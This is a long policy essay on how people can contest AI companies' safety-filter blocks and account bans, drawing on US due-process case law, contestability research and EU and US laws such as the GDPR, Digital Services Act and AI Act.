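| Blocked questions on other medical subjects | 500 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| Mistakes under the company's rule | 800 | 150 |
| Mistakes under the clinicians' rule | 1,200 | 1,050 |

By the company's count, mistakes fall by 81 percent. The total also falls by the clinicians' count, because the filter handles other subjects much better. But the charge that retraining absorbs dissent is correct for the clinicians who complained about poisoning questions. They now get 50 answers where they used to get 300, partly because of their own reports.

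Birhane and colleagues give a more serious example, computer vision used to target refugees. Such a system harms refugees however well it performs, so involving people to improve its accuracy doesn't address the harm. A more accurate version could harm more of them. Refugees who object to being targeted at all gain nothing if engineers treat their objection as a report of poor image recognition.

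Many disputes combine facts and values. Whether a chatbot should answer questions about ricin depends partly on how much its answers would help a poisoner, which experts can investigate. It also depends on how much risk to strangers is worth accepting for better care of patients, which experts can't settle by measurement. A company might retrain its model to address the first question and believe it has also dealt with the second.

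### How to tell absorption from a response

A critic can make the charge of absorption impossible to disprove by calling a company unresponsive when it ignores a complaint and accusing it of co-opting the complainant when it acts on one. *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective* warns that the idea of co-optation can itself have problematic implications when scholars apply it to gender equality work in universities. Anyone who accuses an AI company of absorbing dissent should therefore be able to say what a real response would have looked like.

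| What to check | Evidence of absorption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger's own case | The company uses the report but leaves a wrong decision in place | The company corrects the decision in time to help |
| The reply | The challenger gets a receipt or nothing | The company tells the challenger what it decided and why |
| The rule | The filter enforces the disputed rule more exactly | The company changes the rule in response to an argument against it |
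| Influence | Only the company's staff decide what complaints mean | People affected help to set the rule or can have someone outside review it |

Anthropic's August biology update gave people with everyday health questions a better filter and a public explanation, so it would be unfair to say that the company merely absorbed their complaints. Toxicologists got only the explanation, which didn't include the company's assessment of any particular argument for unblocking their field.

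To test the harsher claim, that complaining backfires, a company could train two versions of a filter that differ only in whether the training data include users' complaints. It could then run both on the complainants' original questions and on similar ones from people who never complained. If the version trained with complaints blocked more of these questions, complaining would have backfired.

The company would have to report results separately for people who said the filter had misread them and people who said the rule was wrong. Suppose 900 people in the first group and 100 in the second each complained about one blocked question. If complaining got 600 of the first group's questions unblocked and none of the second's, the company could truthfully announce that complaining had worked for 60 percent of users, without mentioning that it had failed for everyone who challenged the rule.

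## What due process and contestability research requires

Courts have spent much longer than AI companies working out what an institution owes someone who disputes its decision. In the United States, the main doctrine is procedural due process, which requires government officials to follow fair procedures before taking away a person's life, liberty or property. More recently, design researchers have studied how to build similar protections into software. Work in both fields can help a company decide how to treat people who think a filter's threshold is wrong, but not where to set the threshold.

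### The elements of a fair hearing

In the late 1960s, a group of New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a hearing. The city then began requiring caseworkers who doubted that a recipient still qualified to discuss it with the recipient first. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the recipient got a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review, and could submit a written statement. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards.

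This was far more than a chatbot user gets after a blocked question. But the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) found it inadequate, because recipients could not speak to the official who made the final decision or question witnesses against them. Many recipients couldn't write well enough to make their case in writing, and even a good writer can't see which points the official doubts and respond to them.

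The Court required the city to give recipients notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to present evidence and answer witnesses in person, before the payments stopped. Recipients could bring a lawyer if they hired one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision. An official who already knew something about the case could still hear it, unless they had taken part in the decision under review. The Court did not require a full trial or a long written opinion.

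Restoring someone's payments did not always resolve the dispute. Juan DeJesus, one of the people who sued, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, although he said he didn't use drugs. The city restored them the day after he filed his complaint, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had decided whether he was right. He had a case remedy without a reasoned answer, and officials could have stopped his payments again on the same grounds.

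A fuller list of what a hearing might include comes from the federal judge Henry Friendly (1975), in *Some Kind of Hearing*. It remains influential, both for its contents and for their order of priority:

1. an unbiased decider
2. notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it
3. a chance to argue against the action
4. a right to present evidence and call witnesses
5. a right to know the opposing evidence
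6. a right to cross-examine opposing witnesses
7. a decision that relies only on the evidence presented
8. a lawyer or other representative
9. a record of the evidence
10. written findings and reasons

Courts don't grant every item on the list in every case. The minimum is notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decider. Written reasons come last on the list, but they should rank higher when the decider is a company's reviewer whom the user never meets. Someone at a hearing can see whether the official is listening, but a banned user who gets a one-line rejection can't tell whether anyone read the appeal.

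### How much process a decision deserves

Six years after *Goldberg*, the Court explained in *Mathews v. Eldridge* how to decide which protections a case needs. The opinion appears in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him by letter that he no longer seemed disabled, and invited more evidence. He disputed part of the letter in writing, but the agency ended his benefits. He sued, arguing that he should have had the kind of hearing *Goldberg* required before his benefits ended.

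The Court weighed three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
3. the government's interests, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

The Court ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits did not depend on being poor, so it thought wrongly losing them would usually do less harm than wrongly losing welfare. Most decisions relied on medical reports, and recipients could read their files and reply in writing. Anyone who eventually won got full back pay, although a final decision took more than a year.

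The Court didn't reduce the three factors to a formula, but a simple one helps to show how they work. Let w be the chance that a review corrects a wrong decision, L the loss that the correction prevents, and C the cost of the review, including any harm from letting the wrong person through. The review is worth having if

w × L > C

If a careful review of an account ban costs $5 (an invented figure) and 10.6 of every 100 appeals succeed, as at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the review is worth its cost when a wrongful ban costs the user more than 5/0.106, or about $47. Losing a paid subscription, two years of saved work and a tool they use every day could easily cost someone more than that.

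A single blocked question usually matters much less, because the user can reword it, accept the fallback answer or look elsewhere. Suppose the average wrongful block causes 50 cents' worth of trouble, and reviews would correct half of the blocks that people challenge. Each review is then worth 25 cents on average but costs $5, so a company has no good reason to have a person review every blocked question.

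An emergency nurse with a poisoned patient has far more at stake than someone asking an idle question. But in *Mathews*, the Court said that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" shapes procedural rules. A company that followed this approach strictly would design its process for people asking idle questions and leave the nurse with a feedback button. It could do better by handling different kinds of cases separately, for instance by giving hospitals with verified accounts an urgent review line. If everyone could use that line, it would quickly fail, because anyone who wanted an answer sooner could call their question urgent.

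The timing of a review matters as much as its thoroughness. *Goldberg* required a hearing before the payments stopped because a welfare recipient might have nothing to live on while waiting. Eldridge could wait for a hearing until after his disability benefits stopped because back pay would repair most of the damage. An account is more like Eldridge's benefits, since the company can restore it later and close it again if the restoration was a mistake. The company could usually let the owner read and download old conversations during the review, which would make the wait less harmful.

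A blocked question is harder because an answer that comes too late is useless to the nurse, but the company can't take back a dangerous answer once it has sent one. Holding a hearing before each block would therefore be reckless for questions about weapons. In a footnote to its due-process ruling in *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court lists cases in which officials could act before a hearing because the public was at risk, such as by seizing food unfit to eat. A company that blocks a new jailbreak within hours can make the same argument, but the footnote describes acting first "pending a later hearing", which users of AI systems rarely get.

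### Why companies might owe less, or as much

Constitutional due process binds governments, so the nurse can't use it against Anthropic or OpenAI. Verfassungsblog points out that large businesses usually don't have to meet the transparency and accountability standards that apply to public authorities.

The best argument for asking less of companies than of governments is that people can leave companies. Lyons and colleagues studied responses to a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. One submission called for a higher standard for government decisions because governments hold great power and individuals can't disengage from them. A welfare recipient can't switch to an office with different rules, but a chatbot user can open an account elsewhere. Adobe also warned in its submission that formal reviews could hurt small businesses. Even for government decisions, the Court in *Mathews*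 cautioned against copying courtroom procedures wholesale.

Switching companies is a limited remedy, because a person whose work depends on one company's tools loses a lot by moving, and rival companies may block the same subjects. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) argues that the due-process tradition should inform safeguards for automated scoring systems. It recommends that regulators test the systems for fairness and accuracy, and that people have a meaningful chance to challenge scores that put them in the wrong category.

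US law already requires some private organisations to use fair procedures. A private university must give a student accused of misconduct notice of the charges and a meaningful opportunity to respond, according to a note by the law firm Severson. The university does not have to let the student cross-examine witnesses at a live hearing, and courts should let it devise its own method. Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, observes that the ideal of a fair hearing has spread to many institutions that have no constitutional duty to follow it. Its core idea is that people facing a harmful decision have "the right to know why and to respond".

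The university model suits AI companies well. It doesn't require support teams to act like courts, and it allows a quick, cheap process when little is at stake. But it rules out a ban with no usable reason and no review, which is what some of the people who lost accounts in 2026 described. The case for extending the model to single blocked questions is weaker, except where the company repeatedly blocks the same group of people. For a toxicologist, being blocked fifty times a month is closer to losing an account than to missing one answer.

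### When the rule is inside the software

A hearing works best when the dispute concerns the facts of one case. In 1908 the Supreme Court required a hearing for people in Denver whose special tax depended on facts about their own situation. In 1915 it refused one to people who objected to an across-the-board tax in the same city, because it is impractical to give everybody a direct say in a rule that affects everybody. People who object to a general rule have to rely on politics or, when an agency makes the rule, on a separate process in which the agency publishes its proposal and invites comments.

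Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems combine rulemaking with decisions about individual cases and follow the safeguards of neither. Programmers often change the meaning of a rule when they translate it into code, usually by accident. The changed rule can affect thousands of people, but nobody had a chance to comment on it. At a hearing, the affected person may not be able to find the change. Citron found that the automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record (an audit trail) of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Hearing officers also tend to assume that the computer is right.

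*Mathews* makes the problem worse because courts applying it weigh costs and benefits one person at a time. Suppose an expert would charge $100,000 to work out why a benefits system keeps making the same mistake, and each person affected loses $2,000. No single hearing could justify the expense, but if the mistake affects 3,000 people, they lose $6 million in total, far more than the expert's report would cost. Citron proposes replacing part of the contest between two sides with official quality control, so that finding a fault in the code doesn't depend on whether one claimant can pay for an investigation.

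A safety classifier merges rule and decision even more thoroughly than a benefits program. Its training starts from a written constitution, but the rule it applies consists of its trained weights and the threshold, so nobody can read that rule as they would a written one. A reviewer who checks only whether the nurse's question scored above the threshold will find that it did, and she will lose. She needs a reviewer who can ask whether the score makes sense for questions like hers.

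In Idaho, a lawsuit did challenge the rule that officials were actually using. The state's Medicaid programme pays for the care of adults with developmental disabilities, and officials used a formula to set each person's budget. After the state cut many of the budgets, a group of people who depended on the care sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Officials had treated the formula as a trade secret, but the lawsuit exposed both the formula and serious flaws in the data behind it. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process, and ordered the state to fix it.

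In Australia's robodebt scheme, people won individual appeals for years while the government kept sending out notices. The Idaho plaintiffs instead sued as a group, obtained the budget formula and challenged the data behind it, so their win also changed the budgets of people who had never complained. But they needed lawyers, experts, four years and a constitutional claim against a state. An AI company's users have no such claim, and a classifier with millions of learned parameters is much harder to examine than a budget formula.

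Winning such a case doesn't make the next one easy. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* describes a workshop on automated government decisions at which a woman with severe physical disabilities spoke about how hard it was to challenge the Idaho Medicaid agency after it adopted a new automated process. The workshop's organisers recommended that governments stop contractors from using trade secrecy to frustrate challenges. They also wanted agencies to run realistic cases through the process for contesting decisions before using a new system.

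They also recommend that if the law promises medically necessary care, the factors in the software should not become the only way to prove necessity. A claimant should be able to raise a relevant fact that the software ignores. This would help the nurse directly, since she might point out that she is writing from a hospital's account during a shift. The classifier reads only text, so a reviewer who is allowed to consider only the same text can't do much better.

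### Four kinds of right to contest

Legislators who want to give people a right to contest AI decisions have to choose how much of it to spell out. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises four possibilities that the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban described in 2021. Legislators can set the details, such as deadlines and the form of a complaint, or state a general right and leave the details to others. They can provide only a process for complaining, or also specify grounds on which the complainant is entitled to win.

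The examples in this table are invented, to show what each kind could mean for blocked questions.

| | Details fixed in advance | Details left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | The company must answer every challenge within seven days | The company must offer a fair way to challenge a block |
| Process and grounds for winning | The company must answer within seven days and lift any block on a subject it has listed as allowed | The company must offer a fair way to challenge a block and must not block requests unreasonably |

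Kaminski and Urban also studied working examples, including the US law on credit card billing errors. The law defines a billing error and gives the card company 30 days to acknowledge a written dispute and at most 90 to resolve it. The company can't try to collect the disputed sum in the meantime. Millions of people use cards under these rules, so a private business can evidently run a detailed process for many small disputes.

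A general right is easier to write and adapts more easily to new technology, but it lets the company fill in the details. Lyons and colleagues note that Kaminski has questioned whether a company whose interests differ from its users' will design an adequate process. Strict rules suit deadlines, because anyone can check whether a company met them. Fixed grounds are riskier, since a list of subjects that the company must always allow could be out of date by the next model.

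A right to a process alone would disappoint the people with the most to complain about. If the company's policy is to block questions about toxicology, a toxicologist could get a prompt and courteous review and still lose, because the reviewer would correctly find that the policy applied. To win, the toxicologist needs grounds to argue that the policy itself is unreasonable.

### Contestability by design

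Design researchers want people to be able to raise such arguments earlier, while the company is still building the system. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) contrasts this approach with that of legal scholars, who have focused on a right to contest decisions. In 2019 the legal scholar Marco Almada proposed "contestability by design", which would let people challenge assumptions and design choices at each stage. A representative group of those affected would help design the system, which would give people the information and channels they need to get a human to intervene. For a safety filter, the company could show clinicians the draft rules and a few hundred sample decisions before launch.

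In 2022, Kars Alfrink and co-authors turned the idea into a framework with five recommended features: built-in protections against harmful behaviour, interactive control over automated decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. They also recommend working practices, such as quality checks after launch and third-party oversight. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) proposes a scale with more than twenty criteria for measuring how contestable a system is. With a combined score, a system could earn points for its explanations and interface even if nobody had the power to reverse its decisions. It would be safer to make that power a condition for getting any score.

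Much of the early design work served experts who use a system rather than people subject to its decisions. Lyons and colleagues describe a tool that evaluated psychotherapists from their sessions. Its designers wanted therapists to be able to trace a score to its source, correct errors and record disagreement, so that an employer couldn't judge them by the score alone. The therapists were unusual because they were both experts and the people being assessed. A loan applicant, by contrast, has a stake in the decision but often lacks the expertise to find errors in it.

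Like the therapists, the nurse knows more about her subject, treating ricin poisoning, than the engineers who built the filter, and she also bears the consequences of its decision. A good process would use her knowledge to improve the filter and also reopen her case. If the company treats her only as an expert, it will collect her correction without reopening her case, and if it treats her only as a dissatisfied customer, it may reopen the case but never ask what she knows.

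Most of the 65 submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed described contestability as a way to appeal a decision after it was made. Such appeals are better than nothing, but the AI Now Institute, a research group, found governments using them as an excuse to resist reforming automated systems, arguing that ordinary appeals would correct any errors. Appeals often don't work well enough to justify that argument. In Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had trouble finding instructions, and some never got a response.

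### Letting a system argue back

Some computer scientists want the AI system itself to take part in the dispute. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) say that the challenger must supply grounds, and that a contestable system must be able to explain itself, exchange arguments with the challenger, and correct itself if the challenger is right.

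They distinguish three things that can be challenged. In their example, a bank's model refuses a loan to anyone without continuous employment, and counts any career break as an interruption. One applicant might contest the refusal with evidence that an employer encouraged the break for training. Another might contest the reasoning as biased because it treats parental leave as an interruption. A regulator might contest the whole model without reference to any applicant. The nurse can likewise challenge the block on her question, the classifier's tendency to treat the word "ricin" as a sign of an attack, or the policy of blocking toxicology.

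Each target needs a different explanation. A common technique highlights the words that contributed most to a classifier's score. It might show the nurse that "ricin" triggered the block, which could help her reword the question. But as Leofante and colleagues point out, highlighted words don't show how the model got from those words to its decision, so she has little basis for challenging its reasoning.

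Computational argumentation represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. In its simplest form, an argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if all the arguments that attack it have fallen. It falls if an argument that stands attacks it. Suppose the nurse's case begins like this:

- A: The chatbot should answer, because the question is about treating a patient.
- B: A is not good enough, because anyone can claim to have a patient.
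- C: B doesn't apply, because the request came from a verified hospital account.

Nothing attacks C, so C stands, B falls and A stands. The company then adds D, that someone may have stolen the hospital's password. Now D stands, C falls, B stands again and A falls. The nurse has lost this round, but she knows exactly what to answer, which she wouldn't if the company had only replied "We have reviewed your feedback." She might be able to answer D with the hospital's login records.

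Somebody still has to decide whether a bare possibility of theft is enough to defeat C, and clinicians and security staff may disagree about that. Neural networks don't normally decide by weighing listed arguments, so a tidy diagram could misrepresent what the classifier did. Leofante and colleagues stress that explanations must be faithful to the model's real reasoning. Their article is a proposal and doesn't test the method on people with a grievance. The method would probably work better as a tool for human reviewers, who could use it to record which objections they accepted or rejected.

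### Whether appeals make decisions seem fairer

Experiments suggest that adding an appeal doesn't automatically make people feel fairly treated. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several appeal designs in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), an online experiment about social media moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

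Participants' appeals offer a likely explanation. Many disputed the decision, but some objected to content moderation itself, to the use of automation, or to inconsistency across the system. An appeal form that can only restore one post can't address those objections.

A later experiment found that the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people scenarios about automated loan decisions, and varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether the applicant could contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected how fair the procedure seemed or how informed people felt. Leofante and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that contestability can change how fair people think an AI system is.

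The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a loan and a social media post differ in their stakes and in what people expect from the institution. Explanations also have limits. Nahar and colleagues found in 2026 that they didn't raise satisfaction when refusals were frequent.

Perceived fairness is also a poor target on its own. A company could design a pleasant appeal form that never changes a decision, and people might like it until they learned that nobody's appeal had succeeded. A more useful experiment would take people whose blocks or bans independent experts consider wrong, randomly assign them to different kinds of review, and count how many get the right result in time.

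### A working design

Together, the law and the research support six protections for people who challenge an AI company's decision. Each one faces objections that it would cost too much, take too long, and be abused by people trying to get what they shouldn't have.

| Protection | Cost | Speed | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case number and a stated reason | Staff have to maintain a set of accurate reasons | A reason written by a person would delay the notice | Attackers learn what to change |
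| Review separate from the training team | The company pays for a second group of experts | Reviewers need time to understand the case | Spammers can flood the reviewers |
| A decision before the case becomes training data | Engineers have to track disputed records | An active attack can't wait | An attacker could appeal to delay a fix |
| A record of whether the rule changed | Someone has to link challenges to later updates | Extra paperwork could slow updates | Attackers learn which gaps remain |
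| Published overturn rates | Reliable figures need audits | The figures come out months late | The company can pick a flattering measure |
| No penalty for challenging | More people will appeal | The queue will get longer | A false appeal costs the sender nothing |

The case number and reason provide the notice that *Goldberg* required, and software can attach both instantly. The reason should distinguish between a subject that the company blocks by policy and a request that may have fallen into the safety margin, because the user would argue differently in each case. It needn't reveal the score or the trigger words. Anthropic already publishes the subjects that its filter blocks, so telling a user which applied would give an attacker little help. A random case number would also ease the conflict with privacy, because the company could remove the nurse's name from her report and still post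 a reply that she could collect with her number.

The second protection follows from the rule that nobody should review a decision they helped to make. Redish and McCall (2018), in *Due Process, Free Expression, and the Administrative State*, warn that adjudicators inside an agency start with a preference for the agency's position. Engineers who have spent months training a filter would probably share this preference. A separate team in the same company is only partly independent, so an outside body would be better for serious cases, and some laws already require one. The reviewers must have the power to lift a block or restore an account. To control the cost, software could sort the challenges first, and people could then decide account bans, repeated blocks of the same user and a random sample of the rest. The sorting software should be able to use new evidence.

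The third protection prevents the company from settling the dispute by labelling the disputed example. If engineers add the nurse's question to the training data as "harmful" while her challenge is pending, the next filter will classify it as harmful before anyone has considered her argument. Attacks need an exception, under which the company could block a dangerous technique at once and mark the disputed examples as provisional. If the reviewers hadn't reached a decision within, say, 30 days, the engineers would have to remove the examples from the next training run. The temporary block would stay in place throughout, so an attacker couldn't gain time by appealing.

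People who challenge a policy depend most on the fourth protection, which would require the company to record whether each type of argument led it to change the rule, the threshold or the training examples, and why. This is a modest version of the audit trail that Citron found missing from benefits systems. The company needn't write to everyone separately, since one reasoned reply can answer 500 nurses who make the same point. It could leave out technical details that would help an attacker and still say, for example, that it considered exempting clinical questions but decided against it because it couldn't verify who was asking.

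Overturn rates are useful only if readers know what they measure. In *Mathews*, the parties cited rates for the same benefits programme that ranged from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of one group of appeals. The Court called such figures relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage. An AI company's figures would have the same problem. If reviewers reversed 100 bans, 70 of them after users supplied new evidence, only the other 30 would show that the company had misjudged the evidence it already had. A company should therefore publish the number of decisions, appeals and reversals, say how many reversals depended on new evidence, and have independent experts check a sample of unappealed cases.

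The last protection, against penalties, is the most open to abuse. In his dissent in *Goldberg*, Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people who knew they weren't entitled to the money, and could rarely get it back. The majority in *Mathews* likewise expected that most people would demand a hearing if their benefits continued until it was over. An AI company can avoid this problem by keeping a ban in force during the appeal, so that a spammer gains nothing from delay. It can also limit how many appeals each account may send and automatically reject identical copies. But it shouldn't count a failed appeal against the user.

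*The Right to Game AI-Systems* is more radical and proposes gaming itself as a speculative right. The idea is a useful provocation where a system ranks or profiles people without asking them, but it would be a bad rule for a filter on weapons content. A company can punish someone for getting around a safeguard and still protect them when they argue openly that the safeguard is wrong.

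## Legal rights to reasons, human review and an outside decision

US constitutional due process doesn't bind private companies, but several other laws give people rights against them. Lawmakers wrote these laws mostly with lenders, employers and social media platforms in mind. When a computer rejects a loan application, the applicant can often demand that a person review it, but a nurse usually can't demand the same when a chatbot refuses to answer a question.

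The main laws stood as follows in December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | What the person can demand | Who decides | Who could order a change to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Human intervention, a chance to respond and to contest the decision | The organisation | A data protection authority or court |
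| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A hosting service restricts a user's content or account as illegal or against its terms | A statement of reasons | The company | A regulator |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | An online platform does the same, or rejects a report about content | A free internal review and a reasoned answer | The company, under qualified staff | A regulator |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The same as Article 20 | An outside review | A certified body, whose rulings don't bind the platform | A regulator |
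| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with serious effects that relies on a listed high-risk AI system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The organisation that used the system | A market surveillance authority |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | The organisation | The data protection regulator or a court |
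| Colorado, SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Software materially influences an adverse decision about, for example, a loan or job | An explanation, correction of wrong data, and human reconsideration where commercially reasonable | The organisation | The attorney general, through the courts |
| California privacy regulations, from January 2027 | Software replaces, or nearly replaces, human judgement about, for example, a job or home | Information about the logic, and either an opt-out or a human appeal | The business | The state privacy agency or attorney general |

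### Credit scores and the GDPR

The GDPR allows a fully automated decision with serious effects only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 lets the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision, though the human may still confirm it. Another article entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic behind the automated decision.

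In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, she might have been unable to get an explanation, because the lender would owe her one but only the agency could give it. The same reasoning could apply to an account ban that a reviewer approves simply because software scored the account as dangerous.

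The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025 concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by showing how different data would have changed the result. This would help the customer get a contract next time (recourse), but it might not reveal whether the check was unfair. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The people in Idaho whose care budgets depended on a secret formula had to sue to get the formula before a court.

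Account closures can also fall under Article 22. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. It found that the human involvement in the closures was little more than symbolic, and the drivers had lost income. Someone who earns a living with a chatbot could make a similar argument about a ban, but someone who uses it to plan holidays would probably fail.

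These rights are a poor fit for a single refused question, because the nurse would have to show that the refusal seriously affected her, and the person most at risk is her patient.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states announced their position on the package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and then had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a text and adopt it.

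### Complaints to platforms

Under the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2022), these duties depend on the type of company. Article 17 applies to all hosting services, which store information for their users, while Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms and exempt small firms, as shown in the table of contents reproduced by EMR (2022).

Article 20 contains much of what the research on due process recommends. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform must reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint shows the decision was wrong. It must also send the user its decision with reasons and mention the right to go to an outside body. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone.

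The rule doesn't clearly say that a person must read every complaint. A platform might argue that assigning one employee to oversee software that handles thousands of appeals is enough. But if nobody can realistically intervene before a rejection goes out, the decision looks automated. Rejections within a minute, like those some banned ChatGPT users described in November 2026, would be very hard to defend under Article 20.

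### What outside dispute bodies achieve

Users who lose a complaint to the platform, or who don't want to complain there first, can go to a certified dispute body. This is usually free for users, and the platform pays. Nine bodies were operating in eight EU countries when *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reviewed their first reports. Eder and Russo work for one of these bodies, User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation services, so they have an interest in the system's success.

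Appeals Centre Europe, another of the bodies, covers six social media services and no chatbots. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions.

| Result at Appeals Centre Europe | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
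| Never received the content and decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users therefore formally won 88 percent of the time, but in most of those cases the Centre never saw the disputed content. When it did see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of cases. The 59 percent figure isn't the platforms' overall error rate, because people choose which disputes to bring.

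People who had lost an account did worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but Appeals Centre Europe could review fewer than 150. It overturned about 35 percent of the bans it reviewed. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram. Platforms sometimes told the Centre they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. A default ruling helps the user very little, because it contains no finding about the ban that might persuade the platform to lift it.

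Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their rulings. At User Rights, the final outcome matched the ruling in about 90 percent of cases at TikTok but only about 13 percent at Meta. Those figures include cases that the platform won. Eder and colleagues also report that complainants got what they wanted 69 percent of the time at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and under 7 percent at Meta.

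Meta's record looks better in a report by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, which said that by August 2025 Meta had carried out around half of Appeals Centre Europe's rulings against it. That share counts only the cases in which Meta responded. In a hypothetical example, a platform that responds to 200 of 1,000 rulings and carries out 100 can truthfully report a rate of 50 percent, although only 10 percent of the users who won rulings benefited.

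Some disputes end early because the platform corrects its own decision. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start, and 35.8 percent of its completed cases ended this way. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. This approach could suit AI companies too, because someone at the company would see the user's argument before an outsider has to rule on it. It would still be too slow for a nurse with a patient waiting, given that Appeals Centre Europe's decisions took 65 days on average.

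### How far the Digital Services Act reaches chatbots

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, minors and public security. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* adds that OpenAI must undergo an independent audit every year.

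The designation doesn't give users a right to appeal refusals. Under the definition in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, an online platform stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't disseminated to the public, so Articles 20 and 21 probably don't cover it. According to Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options*, outside dispute settlement is available only for services that count as platforms.

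Other parts of ChatGPT look more like a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid, because it stores what users type, which makes it a hosting service, and lets people publish customised versions called GPTs, which is closer to what a platform does. If they are right, a user who was banned over something they typed should get reasons under Article 17, and someone whose public GPT was removed from OpenAI's store could complain under Article 20. In its report on 2025, OpenAI acknowledges that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but doesn't say which.

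Even if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, its refusal to answer the nurse may fall outside Article 17. That article applies when a company restricts something because it is illegal or against its terms. AI companies often block questions that are neither. Anthropic's assurance that a block isn't in itself a violation therefore weakens her claim to a statement of reasons.

She could at least expect to reach a person, because Article 12, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires every service covered by the Act to offer a contact method that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's designated contact point for EU users is an AI chat interface. The company also lists a phone number, but it is a North American toll-free number.

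People who report harmful content because they want a chatbot to block more of it may not get a response either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent reports through OpenAI's EU form. It published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports from one test account are a small sample.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

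Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that organisations make using systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes tools for credit scoring, hiring and deciding who gets public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a human makes the final decision with the system's help. The person affected can ask what part the system played, but Article 86 doesn't entitle them to a new decision. Answering medical questions doesn't by itself put a general chatbot on the list, and the nurse can't use Article 86 to challenge the chatbot's refusal.

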